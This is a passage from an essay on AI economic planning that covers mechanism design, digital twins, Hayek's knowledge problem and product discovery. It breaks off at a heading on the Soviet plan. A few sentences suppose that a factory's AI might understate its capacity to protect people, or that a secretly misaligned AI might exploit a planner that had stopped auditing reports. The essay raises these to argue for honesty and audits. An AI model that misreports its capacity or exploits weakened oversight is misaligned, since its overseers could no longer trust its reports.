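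Prices can do especially badly when marginal cost is almost flat, because a small error then causes a huge change in output. The baker had this problem earlier, when a slightly wrong wage made it profitable to bake without limit. Prices do better when many producers have independent costs, because the cheaper ones expand and the more expensive ones cut back. Weitzman's later paper, *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019), found that his rule also holds for governments that choose separately how to control pollution that crosses their borders, if their uncertainties are independent.

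Weitzman rejected the common argument that prices save information, because a planner needs the same facts to choose the right price as the right quantity. He called the smaller number of messages "a pretty thin reed" for preferring prices. He also pointed out that companies almost never use prices to allocate resources internally, and that Ford and General Motors had tried it on a small scale and given up. His argument is a fair objection to the claim that a planner who uses prices needs to know less, but it doesn't refute the theorems about messages, because his planner has already finished collecting information.

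Weitzman's comparison also considers only two simple instructions, a fixed price and a fixed quantity. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* objects that his argument for quantities depends on a fixed tax rate, and that a government could instead vary the rate with the amount of harm. A planner could likewise offer $100 for an extra ball bearing at the planned output and $10 less for each one after that. The producer would then take account of both costs and benefits, and this sliding price would beat the fixed order by about $17. Weitzman left out such schedules because they were expensive to draw up and hard to understand, which would be less of a problem if AIs wrote and read them.

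He also noted that the comparison no longer matters if the planner can adjust its instructions continually and producers respond at once. An AI might come close to this with power plants, whose output New England's grid operator already adjusts every five minutes. It could not do so with a railway tunnel, because much of the tunnel would be dug before the AI learned the true cost.

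## Getting people to report truthfully

A planner that asks people what they need or what they can produce will choose well only if they answer honestly. Even if the planner is aligned, some people gain by lying.

### The factory that could make 100 pumps

Suppose a planner needs 100 pumps a month. Factory A can make all of them for $10 each, including the cost of its manager's and workers' effort. Factory B can make them for $18 each. The planner asks each manager how many pumps the factory can make, sets a target no higher than the answer, and pays a fixed bonus for meeting it. A's manager has reason to answer 80, because an easier target earns the same bonus. The planner then orders the other 20 pumps from B, which wastes $160 a month.

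The manager also has a reason to keep lying. If A makes 95 pumps one month, the planner learns that it can, and may raise the target to 95 for good. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it gave Soviet managers a motive to hide what their factories could do. An AI could inspect the machines and might estimate capacity far better than a ministry did. But the manager knows more than the AI about how hard the staff are working, and can slow the line down while the AI measures it.

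Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people with private information to a desired result. A mechanism designer would change the manager's payment instead of trying to catch the lie. Rules are incentive compatible if reporting the truth is each person's best choice.

### Paying people for the difference they make

The best-known rules of this kind are Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. They work as follows:

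1. Everybody reports what each possible plan would be worth to them, or what it would cost them.
2. The planner chooses the plan with the greatest total reported value.
3. For each person, the planner calculates how well everybody else could have done if that person had not taken part, and compares this with how well they do under the chosen plan.
4. A person whose participation helps the others receives the difference, and a person whose participation hurts them pays it.

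Without factory A, the planner would have to buy all 100 pumps from B for $1,800. If A's manager reports honestly, B makes nothing, so A saves the planner $1,800 and is paid that amount. If the manager claims that A can make only 80, B makes 20 pumps for $360, and A is paid $1,440.

| Report by A's manager | Pumps made by A | Payment to A | A's true cost | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pumps at $10 (true) | 100 | $1,800 | $1,000 | $800 |
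| 80 pumps at $10 | 80 | $1,440 | $800 | $640 |
| 100 pumps at $15 | 100 | $1,800 | $1,000 | $800 |
| 100 pumps at $20 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Hiding 20 pumps now costs A $160, exactly the waste it causes. Exaggerating the cost gains nothing and may lose the whole order.

The general reason is that each person ends up with

own value of the plan + everybody else's reported value of the plan − what everybody else could have had without this person

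The last term doesn't depend on what the person reports. If the person reports honestly, the other two terms add up to the total that the planner maximises. Lying therefore can't leave the person better off, even if other people are lying.

With a single item for sale, these payments amount to a second-price auction, which *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) uses to study language models as bidders. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a spare generator is worth $300 to the butcher and $200 to the baker, the butcher gets it and pays $200, which is what the baker loses by going without.

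The payments have serious weaknesses. Listing the value of every possible plan can require more communication than is feasible, as Nisan and Segal showed for combinations of goods. The managers can also collude. If B's manager reports a cost of $30 per pump, B still makes no pumps, but A's payment rises to $3,000 and the two can share the extra $1,200. Even without collusion, the planner pays $1,800 for pumps that cost $1,000 to make, and must get the other $800 from another source.

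### What no arrangement can do

A different auction, contract or style of bargaining might get the truth for less. Economists can check all of them at once with the revelation principle. If each person does the best they can under a set of rules, given what the others do, a planner can always reach the same outcome by asking people directly for their private information and making honesty their best choice.

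*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) applies this to one seller and one buyer. The seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither person knows the other's number. Each names a price, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. The seller has a reason to ask for more than the cost, and the buyer has a reason to offer less than the value. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of the cost plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of the value plus 1/12. With a cost of 0.3 and a value of 0.9, the seller asks for 0.45, the buyer offers about 0.68, and they trade at about 0.57.

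Suppose a planner instead asks the seller for their true cost and the buyer for their true value, and promises to calculate the prices they would have named and carry out the resulting trade. Lying to the planner would have the same effect as naming a different price while haggling. Both people had already chosen their best price, so they tell the truth.

It follows that a planner who understands how people behave in a market can reproduce the market's results, and that if no truthful scheme can achieve something, no market can either. But people must believe the planner's promise. Once A's manager admits that the factory can make 100 pumps, the planner could order all 100 and keep the extra $800 for people who need it more. An aligned AI might be tempted to do this, because breaking the promise would do some good at the time. The manager would expect this and lie from the start, so the AI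 would need a reputation for keeping promises even when breaking one looked beneficial.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no arrangement between a buyer and a seller can meet all of these conditions:

- They trade whenever the good is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.
- Each does best by reporting honestly, if the other does.
- Nobody who knows their own value or cost expects to lose by taking part.
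- Nobody else puts in money.

The theorem applies when the ranges of possible costs and values overlap and any number within each range could occur. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments illustrate the difficulty. If the cost is 0.3 and the value is 0.9, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.9, so somebody else has to supply the remaining 0.6, which is the entire gain from the trade. The value exceeds the cost half the time, by an average of 1/3, so the possible gains and the subsidy both average 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other arrangement meeting the remaining conditions needs a smaller subsidy on average.

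Without a subsidy, the best arrangement makes the trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, put its average gains at 9/64, which is 27/32 of the maximum possible. The arrangement blocks 7/16 of all worthwhile trades, but only the ones with the least to gain. The haggling described above does equally well.

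| Arrangement | When they trade | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Outside subsidy averaging 1/6 | Value exceeds cost | 100% |
| Best arrangement that pays for itself | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/4 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Cost is below 1/2 and value above it | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/2 | 50% |

A planner could pay the subsidy, but a government could also pay it to people who trade in a market. Either would have to raise the money. The subsidy itself isn't wasted, because the traders receive it, but taxes discourage work. Compared with the best self-financing arrangement, full efficiency adds only 5/32 of the possible gains and requires a subsidy as large as all of them. It is therefore better only if raising each dollar wastes less than about 16 cents. An income tax may waste more than that, though a tax on the output of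 machines perhaps would not.

A planner that can force people to take part can avoid the theorem's limit without outside money. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite an arrangement of this kind by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet. A simpler version charges the buyer and the seller 1/12 each in advance, which covers the subsidy on average. A seller whose cost is above about 0.59 would refuse to pay, because a profitable sale is too unlikely to justify the fee. But if both people joined before learning their own numbers, each would expect to gain 1/12 and would join willingly. People might therefore agree to such a scheme without being forced, as they do with insurance.

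The theorem also matters less when there are many traders. Kang and Vondrák show that the losses from a well-chosen fixed price vanish as a market grows. One buyer among thousands has almost no influence on the price of bread, so they have little reason to hide what bread is worth to them. The problem is worst when a good has one seller and one possible buyer, such as a turbine built for a particular dam or the last plot of land a railway needs.

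### Whether AI could predict the answers

Everything so far assumes that the planner has to ask people what a good costs them or is worth to them. If an AI already knew that a good cost the seller 0.3 and was worth 0.9 to the buyer, it could order the trade at 0.6 and ignore whatever they said. It could probably work out many facts about production for itself, such as how much wood and time a chair takes. What people want and how much they mind doing a job are much harder to observe.

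Researchers have tested this with "digital twins", which are language models given detailed information about a person and asked to answer questions as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from Americans' answers to more than 500 questions each. They then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies, measuring 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, the twins scored 0.748. Models given only basic facts such as age, income and political party scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.20. The correlation matters more to a planner, because a planner has to know who wants a scarce thing more than other people do.

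Twins seem to do better when the questions are closer to the data they were built from. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) built them from an existing long-running German survey, the kind of record a planner might already have. On 183 held-out questions, twins of 500 people reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In a later version of the study that used Claude Opus 5.5, twins with interview and survey data matched 72.8% of people's answers to a national social survey, against 60.4% for twins with only demographic facts. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers.

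But interviews and surveys did not help the twins predict choices with real money at stake, such as how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 without, while people repeating the games differed from their earlier choices by 0.21. This is the most worrying result for a planner, because it has to know how much of one thing a person would give up for another, and these choices come closest to showing that.

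*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately digital twins could predict homeowners' reactions to real advertisements for windows and doors. With data from a half-hour AI interview, the twins' accuracy was about 74%, compared with 73% from demographics. It rose to 79% when the researchers added the person's reaction to a similar advertisement. Even with the person's own explanation of the reaction being predicted, accuracy reached only 82%. The study covered one product category. It also used a small model, so better models may be more accurate.

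Perfect prediction may be the wrong standard anyway. Rothschild points out in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place* that when an AI fails to infer someone's preferences, the person may have only a vague or changing idea of them. Park and colleagues' study seems to support this, since participants answered about a fifth of the questions differently after two weeks.

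### Models that answer on people's behalf

An AI can also ask people for a little information and predict the rest. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a university might assign courses this way. Each student writes one paragraph about what they want, and a language model then chooses between pairs of timetables on the student's behalf about 300 times. The models chose correctly 72% to 75% of the time. That accuracy was enough to raise the value of students' timetables by about 19% compared with relying on the forms that students normally fill in. An existing method that asks students to make 20 such choices themselves raised it by 14%.

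Such a system can tolerate many mistakes if they are random. In a further test, simulated models that were right only 60% of the time still improved the timetables slightly, but models that were right 55% of the time made them worse. The students were simulated too, and every course had unlimited places, so nobody competed for a seat.

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* for auctions of six items that bidders might want in combination. Language models bidding on behalf of 27 simulated people reached 75% of the greatest possible value after two exchanges with each person, while a standard method needed ten.

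Both studies reduce the burden of communication, but neither addresses lying. Huang and colleagues assume that people tell their models the truth and leave misreporting to later work. A student who learned that strong wording led to better timetables could call every preference essential, and the model would pass on the exaggeration.

### Behaving for the algorithm

An AI that never asked people anything would have a similar problem, because people can change what they do as well as what they say. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about how it learned their tastes. People told that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. Nearly half the participants said they adjusted their behaviour to algorithms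 in daily life, for example by ignoring songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

These people only wanted better songs. They would have far more to gain by influencing an AI whose predictions decided how much electricity or housing they received. A household that knew the AI judged its need for heating by its past use might leave the heaters on in empty rooms. This would mislead the AI as a false answer on a form would, but it would also waste energy. Digital twins would therefore probably be less accurate in a planned economy than in today's studies, where people gained nothing by misleading them.

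Prediction can still help if it relies on evidence that people can't easily change, and it doesn't have to be exact. Suppose an AI can tell from the materials and the market for similar goods that a seller's cost is below 0.4 and the buyer's value is above 0.6. It can announce a price of 0.5, and both will accept without revealing anything more. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem no longer applies, because the possible costs and values don't overlap. A mediator in a market could use the same prediction.

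The evidence that is hardest to fake is often the most intrusive to collect. An AI could learn more about how badly a household needs heat by monitoring who is at home and how they sleep, and by reading their medical records. At the extreme, it might examine people's brains. People might reasonably prefer a somewhat worse allocation to being observed so closely.

Anything that reveals what people want can also help somebody exploit them. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for headphones on behalf of consumers described in a few sentences that didn't mention a budget. Another model read the conversations with the seller and estimated the most each consumer would pay. Its estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the true figure, with an average error of $48 on budgets from $50 to $500. Removing every phrase that described the consumer made little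 difference, because the way the model shopped revealed the budget. The consumers were invented to fit particular budgets, so real consumers' budgets may be harder to infer.

A seller with this information could charge each buyer nearly the most they would pay. An aligned planner would not want to do that, but it would hold such information about everybody, and anyone who stole the information or took control of the planner could use it against them. Alavi and Nozari suggest hiding consumers behind an intermediary or combining many people's requests, but then the AI couldn't tailor its choices as closely to each person.

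### When the producers are aligned AIs

Suppose AIs run every factory, farm and power plant, and all share the planner's goal. The AI running factory A aims to get the pumps made as cheaply as possible, so it reports truthfully that it can make 100. The planner doesn't have to pay it $800 for the truth, and the AI has no reason to understate its capacity to avoid a higher target next year. Computing power and message length still limit the planner, but conflicting interests no longer do.

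AIs that willingly reveal what they can do would remove one of the strongest arguments for markets in production. Competition and profit give owners reasons to reveal what they can do, and these AIs wouldn't need such reasons. Managers at competing firms also have secrets to protect from one another, which AIs with a common goal would not.

The argument requires all the AIs to have the same goal, and alignment doesn't guarantee this. An AI aligned with factory A's workers might try to get them an easy target. An AI aligned with a private owner would bargain as hard as the owner wished. Thousands of AIs could each be perfectly aligned with the people they serve and still mislead one another, because those people have conflicting interests.

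Even AIs with the same goal might not always be honest. If factory A's AI thought that the planner underestimated the risk of accidents, it might understate how much the factory could produce in order to protect people. A firm commitment to honesty would prevent this, and the AI could explain its concern instead. One of the AIs might also be secretly misaligned, and it could easily exploit a planner that had stopped checking reports and rewarding honest ones. Some audits would therefore be worth keeping even if they almost never found anything.

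None of this changes what people want for themselves. Anyone who wants a seat at a popular concert, a house on the coast or extra electricity in a shortage gains by claiming to want it more than anyone else does. People who still work will know better than any AI how much they dislike a night shift, and they gain by exaggerating that dislike.

Without money or something like it, it is hard to tell which of these claims are exaggerated. Soumalias and colleagues cite proofs that any rule for assigning combinations of courses that is always Pareto efficient and always rewards honesty must be a dictatorship, which in practice means that students choose in a fixed order. Some business schools therefore give students nearly equal budgets of artificial money and calculate prices at which the courses roughly match demand. American food banks also use artificial money to bid for donated food. A planner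 could allocate concert seats and coastal houses this way. People would have less reason to exaggerate, because spending more on one thing would leave them less for others, and the wealthy would have no advantage. But a household that needs a ventilator would have to spend part of its budget on staying alive, unless the planner could verify the need and give it a larger budget.

AI could make it much easier for people to express what they want. Deng and colleagues found that, on a budget of about $5,000, AI interviewers uncovered 238 distinct customer needs while professional human interviewers uncovered 109, mainly because each AI interview cost a fifth as much. But Kiesling (2026) argues in *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* that people often can't specify what they want in advance and discover it by seeing results. Kiesling's example is a household whose AI charges the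 car and runs the heating overnight. The family might honestly tell it that a full battery matters more than a warm bedroom, then change their minds after one cold night.

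## Knowledge that is tacit or does not exist yet

A family may sincerely tell its AI what it wants, then change its mind after one cold night because it has learned something that nobody knew the day before. Defenders of markets often group this kind of knowledge with knowledge that somebody already has but can't easily pass on. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, claims both that competition makes the best use of knowledge scattered among many people and that it creates new knowledge. The two kinds of knowledge pose separate difficulties for an AI, which might overcome one and not the other.

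### What the person on the spot knows

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek contrasted scientific knowledge, which a group of experts could hold, with knowledge of particular circumstances. For example, a foreman knows that a machine sits idle on Thursdays, and an estate agent knows which owner is about to sell. Hayek argued that such knowledge can't reach a planner as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. A planner's tables might show 1,000 tonnes of timber without showing that half of it is too damp to use. He concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

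That person also needs to know how scarce things are elsewhere. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know why. A local manager could also learn from a planner's shadow price that tin had become scarcer.

Much local knowledge is easy to record. A sensor can show that a machine is idle, and an AI can read the records of every machine without averaging them. Hayek's objection to statistics therefore applies most strongly to a planning office that can only handle summaries.

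Tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, is harder. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and differences from earlier meetings, but she couldn't list these signs.

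An AI might not need the list. It could learn from recordings of many such meetings and from whether the borrowers later repaid. Polanyi also said that teaching somebody the theory of the motor car could not replace a driver's skill. He may have been right about theory, but self-driving cars now drive well. Cosmos Institute accepts this and replies that driving is mostly seeing and moving, whereas the bank manager interprets what people mean. She can steer the conversation, she knows the town, and her reputation suffers if she is wrong. Any recording also reflects somebody's earlier judgement about what was worth recording.

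These advantages seem to be matters of degree. An AI that held the meetings itself could choose its own questions, and a bank could add new kinds of data and keep whichever improved its predictions. But a bank learns whether somebody repays only if it lends to them. If managers have always turned away a certain kind of business, no recording shows whether those businesses would have repaid, and the bank would have to lend to some of them to find out.

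### Who should own the cafés

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models what happens when AI makes local knowledge easy to transfer. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. All three choose how much effort to make, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and no contract can specify this effort in advance. They then divide the proceeds, and each receives the average of what they would add if the three joined the business one at a time, in every possible order. Ownership affects these shares because it determines what each can do before the others have joined.

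The result depends on two numbers:

- λ, the coordination gain, is how many times more an extra bit of effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one.
- α, local autonomy, is the share of that effort's yield that a manager could still get by running their own café without headquarters.

Suppose a manager and headquarters have only the manager's own café to work with, and a little more effort by the manager would yield $60. If α is 0.2, the same effort would yield $12 without headquarters.

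| When the manager joins | Share of orders | Yield if headquarters owns both cafés | Yield if each manager owns one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before headquarters | 1/2 | $0 | $12 |
| After headquarters, before the other manager | 1/6 | $60 × λ | $60 |
| Last | 1/3 | Same in both cases | Same in both cases |

Leaving out the last row, the manager's reward for the extra effort is $10 × λ if headquarters owns the cafés and $6 + $10 = $16 if the managers own them. Central ownership therefore gives managers more reason to work hard if λ exceeds 1.6. The general condition is

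λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't. So central ownership is better whenever this condition holds, and may be better even when the condition fails.

Now suppose each café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has. Headquarters gains nothing from owning the second café until the second manager joins, so the first manager's reward under central ownership falls from $10 × λ to $10. This is less than $16 however large the coordination gain, so the managers should own the cafés. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's argument. If AI can record what the managers know and pass it to headquarters, the original condition applies again.

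Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. If there are *N* similar cafés and it can coordinate only *K* of them, central ownership is better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that can coordinate ten of them needs λ above 12. If AI lets it coordinate all 100, a λ of about 1.2 is enough.

The model leaves out much of what worried Hayek. Once all the parties have joined, the same effort produces the same output whoever owns the cafés, so a lack of local knowledge never leads headquarters to make a bad decision. Ownership matters only because it affects how hard people work. If AIs that all shared the planner's goal ran the cafés, they wouldn't need ownership to motivate them, and the model would contain no reason for local ownership even if some knowledge stayed local.

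A planner could make local decisions without local owners by putting a copy of itself in every café and letting each copy act on what it saw. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect something like this where messages travel too slowly for central control, as with landers on Mars. Local and tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason to let whoever is on the spot decide, guided by prices, but it is a reason for private ownership mainly while people do the work.

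### Evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's best evidence comes from retailing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to promote, when to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and managers at headquarters decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Across American private industry, the share of the four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

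The Mrs. Fields and Walmart examples show that headquarters can take over decisions once it can see what is happening in the shops. The examples are decades old, though, and both companies still had to compete and buy supplies at market prices. The figures on concentration are weaker evidence, because a company can grow by buying its rivals as well as by coordinating its shops better.

The American economist Israel Kirzner, a follower of Mises and Hayek, suggested in *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem* (1984) how a market might show where central direction should stop. He expected companies to grow until the benefits of directing more activity from the centre just offset the loss of knowledge, with competition between large and small companies revealing the best size. If so, chains run by AI would expand until smaller rivals did better, and nobody would have to guess the limit in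 advance. Hurwicz replied in a comment published with the article that nobody had proved this and that mergers could lead to monopoly instead.

AI may also help the smaller rivals. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that many local decisions in a franchise already follow a written manual, while headquarters often holds the hard-to-express knowledge about marketing and supply chains. An AI that absorbed this knowledge could let an independent café owner forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does. This would raise α in the model. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.6, central ownership of the two cafés would need a coordination gain above 2.8 instead of 1.6 to meet the condition.

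Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow this way too, but expect coordination to matter more where businesses depend heavily on one another. They don't measure λ or α, so their evidence can't show which of the two will increase more because of AI. Goldfarb's argument also depends on most people having access to capable AI. He notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

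Information can become centralised even when many people have access to AI. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu warned that a few companies dominated AI, and that much of humanity might end up getting its information from the same model. If a million owners all consult one AI, their market uses less independent knowledge than their number suggests. Acemoglu also argued that control of data keeps new competitors out. Because of both problems, he supported regulation to keep information decentralised. He was also sceptical of AI planning, partly because Hayek's argument was about the creation of information as much as its use.

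### Facts that nobody has yet

Hayek developed this second claim in a 1968 lecture, published in English as Hayek (2002). He said it would be absurd to hold a contest if we knew the winner in advance. Companies compete because nobody knows beforehand who can make a thing most cheaply, or even what people will want. He saw competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused.

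Hayek admitted that this procedure is expensive. An economy could produce more than a market does if a computer held all the knowledge that anybody had "or could acquire", but that computer would already have the results of every experiment. He thought it fairer to compare markets with other methods people could use, such as letting only approved producers make a good. He also conceded that nobody can measure what share of the discoverable facts competition finds, because that would require knowing them all. Nobody can measure this for a planner either, so we can only compare what different systems achieve.

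Kirzner argued that a planner can search only for what it knows is missing. Someone who needs to call a colleague might spend an hour looking for the phone number without noticing that the colleague is in the same room, or is the wrong person to call. *Entrepreneurial Discovery and the Competitive Market Process* (Kirzner, 1997) reserves the word "discovery" for noticing an opportunity that nobody had suspected. For example, if bread costs twice as much in one town as in the next, whoever notices first can make money by moving some. Kirzner thought that the hope of profit makes people alert to such opportunities, though he admitted that economists know little about how.

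Hurwicz answered that everyone, not only planners, acts on incomplete information, and that people can still act sensibly under uncertainty. He called Kirzner's case against planning "not proven". But Kirzner's problem seems worse for a planner in one way, because a planner's oversight affects everyone, while one trader's oversight leaves an opportunity for others.

AI should be good at finding many of these opportunities. Cosmos Institute retells Kirzner's story of a mother who pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that finally calms her teething child. She then realizes it is only marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have made at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had never combined them. An AI could search millions of combinations without needing a profit incentive. It could match cargo with half-empty ships in the same way.

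### The Walkman

Other opportunities aren't in the facts that people already have. Kirzner (1999), in *Creativity and/or Alertness*, compares his alert entrepreneur, who corrects an economy's mistakes, with the economist Joseph Schumpeter's, who disrupts a settled economy. Cosmos Institute's main example is closer to Schumpeter's entrepreneur. In 1979 Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman, a portable tape player that couldn't record, although the rest of the company objected and surveys had consistently found no demand for such a product. Cosmos Institute argues that Sony could not have arrived at the Walkman by asking any number of consumers what they wanted, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

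This is a strong argument against planning from surveys. A digital twin of a music lover in 1978 would probably have given the same discouraging answer as the music lover. But Morita had seen people carry large stereos to the beach and listen to music in their cars, and an AI could have noticed that too. Neither Morita nor the AI could have been sure that people would buy a Walkman. The example shows that somebody had to make the product to find out, but not that this had to happen in a market.

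Cosmos Institute also argues that a planner could never model the economy accurately, because people's wants and ideas change as they trade and as the planner intervenes. This is a good reason to expect any fixed model to fail. But companies also have to forecast demand while their own products change people's tastes, and they manage by watching sales and adjusting. A planner could do the same if it kept testing its predictions.

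### Whether only people can create knowledge

Some critics of planning, such as Davidson (2024) in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, make the stronger claim that AI can have information but not knowledge, because people discover knowledge only through purposeful action. Following the economist Lynne Kiesling, Davidson adds that the knowledge that matters in an economy doesn't exist outside a market.

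This is false as a general claim about discovery. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes new proteins that the company's models designed using reasoning and code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins, and specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and picked which candidates to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target. Nobody knew before the experiment that these proteins would work, and the original ideas came from an AI.

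But about 89% of the designs the AI had chosen did not measurably attach to their targets, and it took laboratory tests to learn which ones did. The models did much better when they started from something that already worked. When they redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that attach to a target, 128 of 182 new versions succeeded.

| Task | Designs tested | Share that worked | Tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
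|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins | 322 | 11% | About 26 |
| Redesigned small antibodies | 182 | 70% | 3 |

The last column assumes that each design succeeds or fails independently of the others. A better AI would need fewer tests, but it would still need some wherever it wasn't certain. We should expect the same pattern in an economy, with an AI predicting the success of small improvements to existing products much better than the success of something new.

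New products are also harder to test than proteins. A laboratory can quickly find out whether one molecule attaches to another, and the result will stay the same. It may take years to find out whether people like a new kind of house, and their preferences may change or depend on whether their neighbours have one.

Davidson could reply that knowledge about a protein is not economic knowledge, such as what people will pay for. But an AI that offers people a new product and watches whether they choose it over others does gain economic knowledge. Whether the trial happens in a market is a separate question.

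In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli argues instead that planning is impossible because only human entrepreneurs are "proactive", meaning able to set new goals. In his account, a thermostat merely acts, and a cleverer machine can choose how to reach a goal somebody has given it. The protein experiments don't refute this, because people had set the models' targets. But an aligned planner doesn't need ultimate goals of its own. Making the Walkman was a new goal for Sony, but it served the familiar goals of making money and letting people enjoy music. An AI told to find things that would improve people's lives could come up with a project like that without anybody suggesting it first.

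### Who should run the trials

If new knowledge comes from trying things, a planner could try them itself, as Barone expected his ministry to do. It could offer a portable tape player in ten towns chosen at random and compare them with ten others. It could publish every failure, whereas companies often keep theirs secret and let rivals repeat them. It could test ideas that would help people but earn no profit. To find out whether people wanted a product, it could let them spend tokens on it, as in the planning models that Dapprich and Greenwood describe.

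An AI planner's main weakness would be in choosing what to try. Suppose the planner judges ideas much better than any single investor does, but ten investors each decide independently.

| Who decides | Good ideas that nobody tries | Bad ideas that somebody tries |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 10% | 5% |
| One investor | 50% | 10% |
| Ten independent investors | 0.1% | 65% |

A good idea goes untried only if all ten investors reject it. Each investor recognizes a good idea only half the time, but together they miss about one in a thousand, while the planner misses one in ten. To do as well by trying some of its rejected ideas at random, the planner would have to try 99% of them.

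The ten investors also waste far more money on bad ideas. Independent trials are better when a trial is cheap and a success is worth a lot, as with a new tape player. They are worse when a failure could hurt many people, as with a new chemical plant beside a town, because one reckless investor is enough to get the plant built. Independent trials therefore work best with some shared safety rules.

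The advantage comes from the investors' different hunches, and disappears if they all share the same one. If all ten followed the advice of one AI, they would miss as many good ideas as that AI did. Acemoglu's warning about a single model therefore applies to discovery as well as to information. A planner could try to create variety by giving separate budgets to AIs with different training and letting each one act without the others' agreement. Copies of a single model would be much less useful, because they would tend to overlook the same things.

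Independent entrepreneurs also risk their own money, as Cosmos Institute notes, though lenders and employees may suffer too if a bet fails. Somebody who spends their savings on an idea probably believes in it, whereas an inventor who asks a planner for free materials has a reason to exaggerate, like the manager of the pump factory. People with poor judgement also tend to lose money, which leaves them less to gamble with. An aligned AI wouldn't need the threat of loss to make it careful with its own ideas, but it would need some way to judge other people's. Relying on private money also means that a poor person with a good idea may not be able to try it. A planner could reduce this problem by giving everybody a budget to risk on experiments.

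Finally, entrepreneurs in a market don't need permission from a central authority. Morita could overrule his colleagues because he had helped found the company. A junior engineer at Sony with the same idea could have taken it to a rival or looked for investors. In a planned economy, an engineer whose proposal the AI rejected could not take it elsewhere. Even an AI that usually judged well would sometimes reject a product that would have been as successful as the Walkman, and nobody would discover the mistake because the product would never be made.

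An AI planner could allow small experiments by setting aside, say, 5% of materials and machine time for anybody to use without approval, as long as they followed the safety rules. But an engineer who made a hundred popular tape players would then need enough materials for a million. If the AI decided who could expand, people would still need its permission, but at a later stage. If the engineer could sell the first hundred, keep the proceeds and buy more equipment, the planned economy would contain a market for new products.

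## Trials of planning against markets

Nobody has let a capable, aligned AI run an economy, so the evidence comes from trials that differ from that case in important ways. Soviet planners directed a whole economy, but mostly without computers and through managers who gained by misleading them. An American charity planned on behalf of members who shared its goal, but it allocated only donated food. Recent tests have used capable AI models as planners, but only for very small jobs.

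### How the Soviet plan worked

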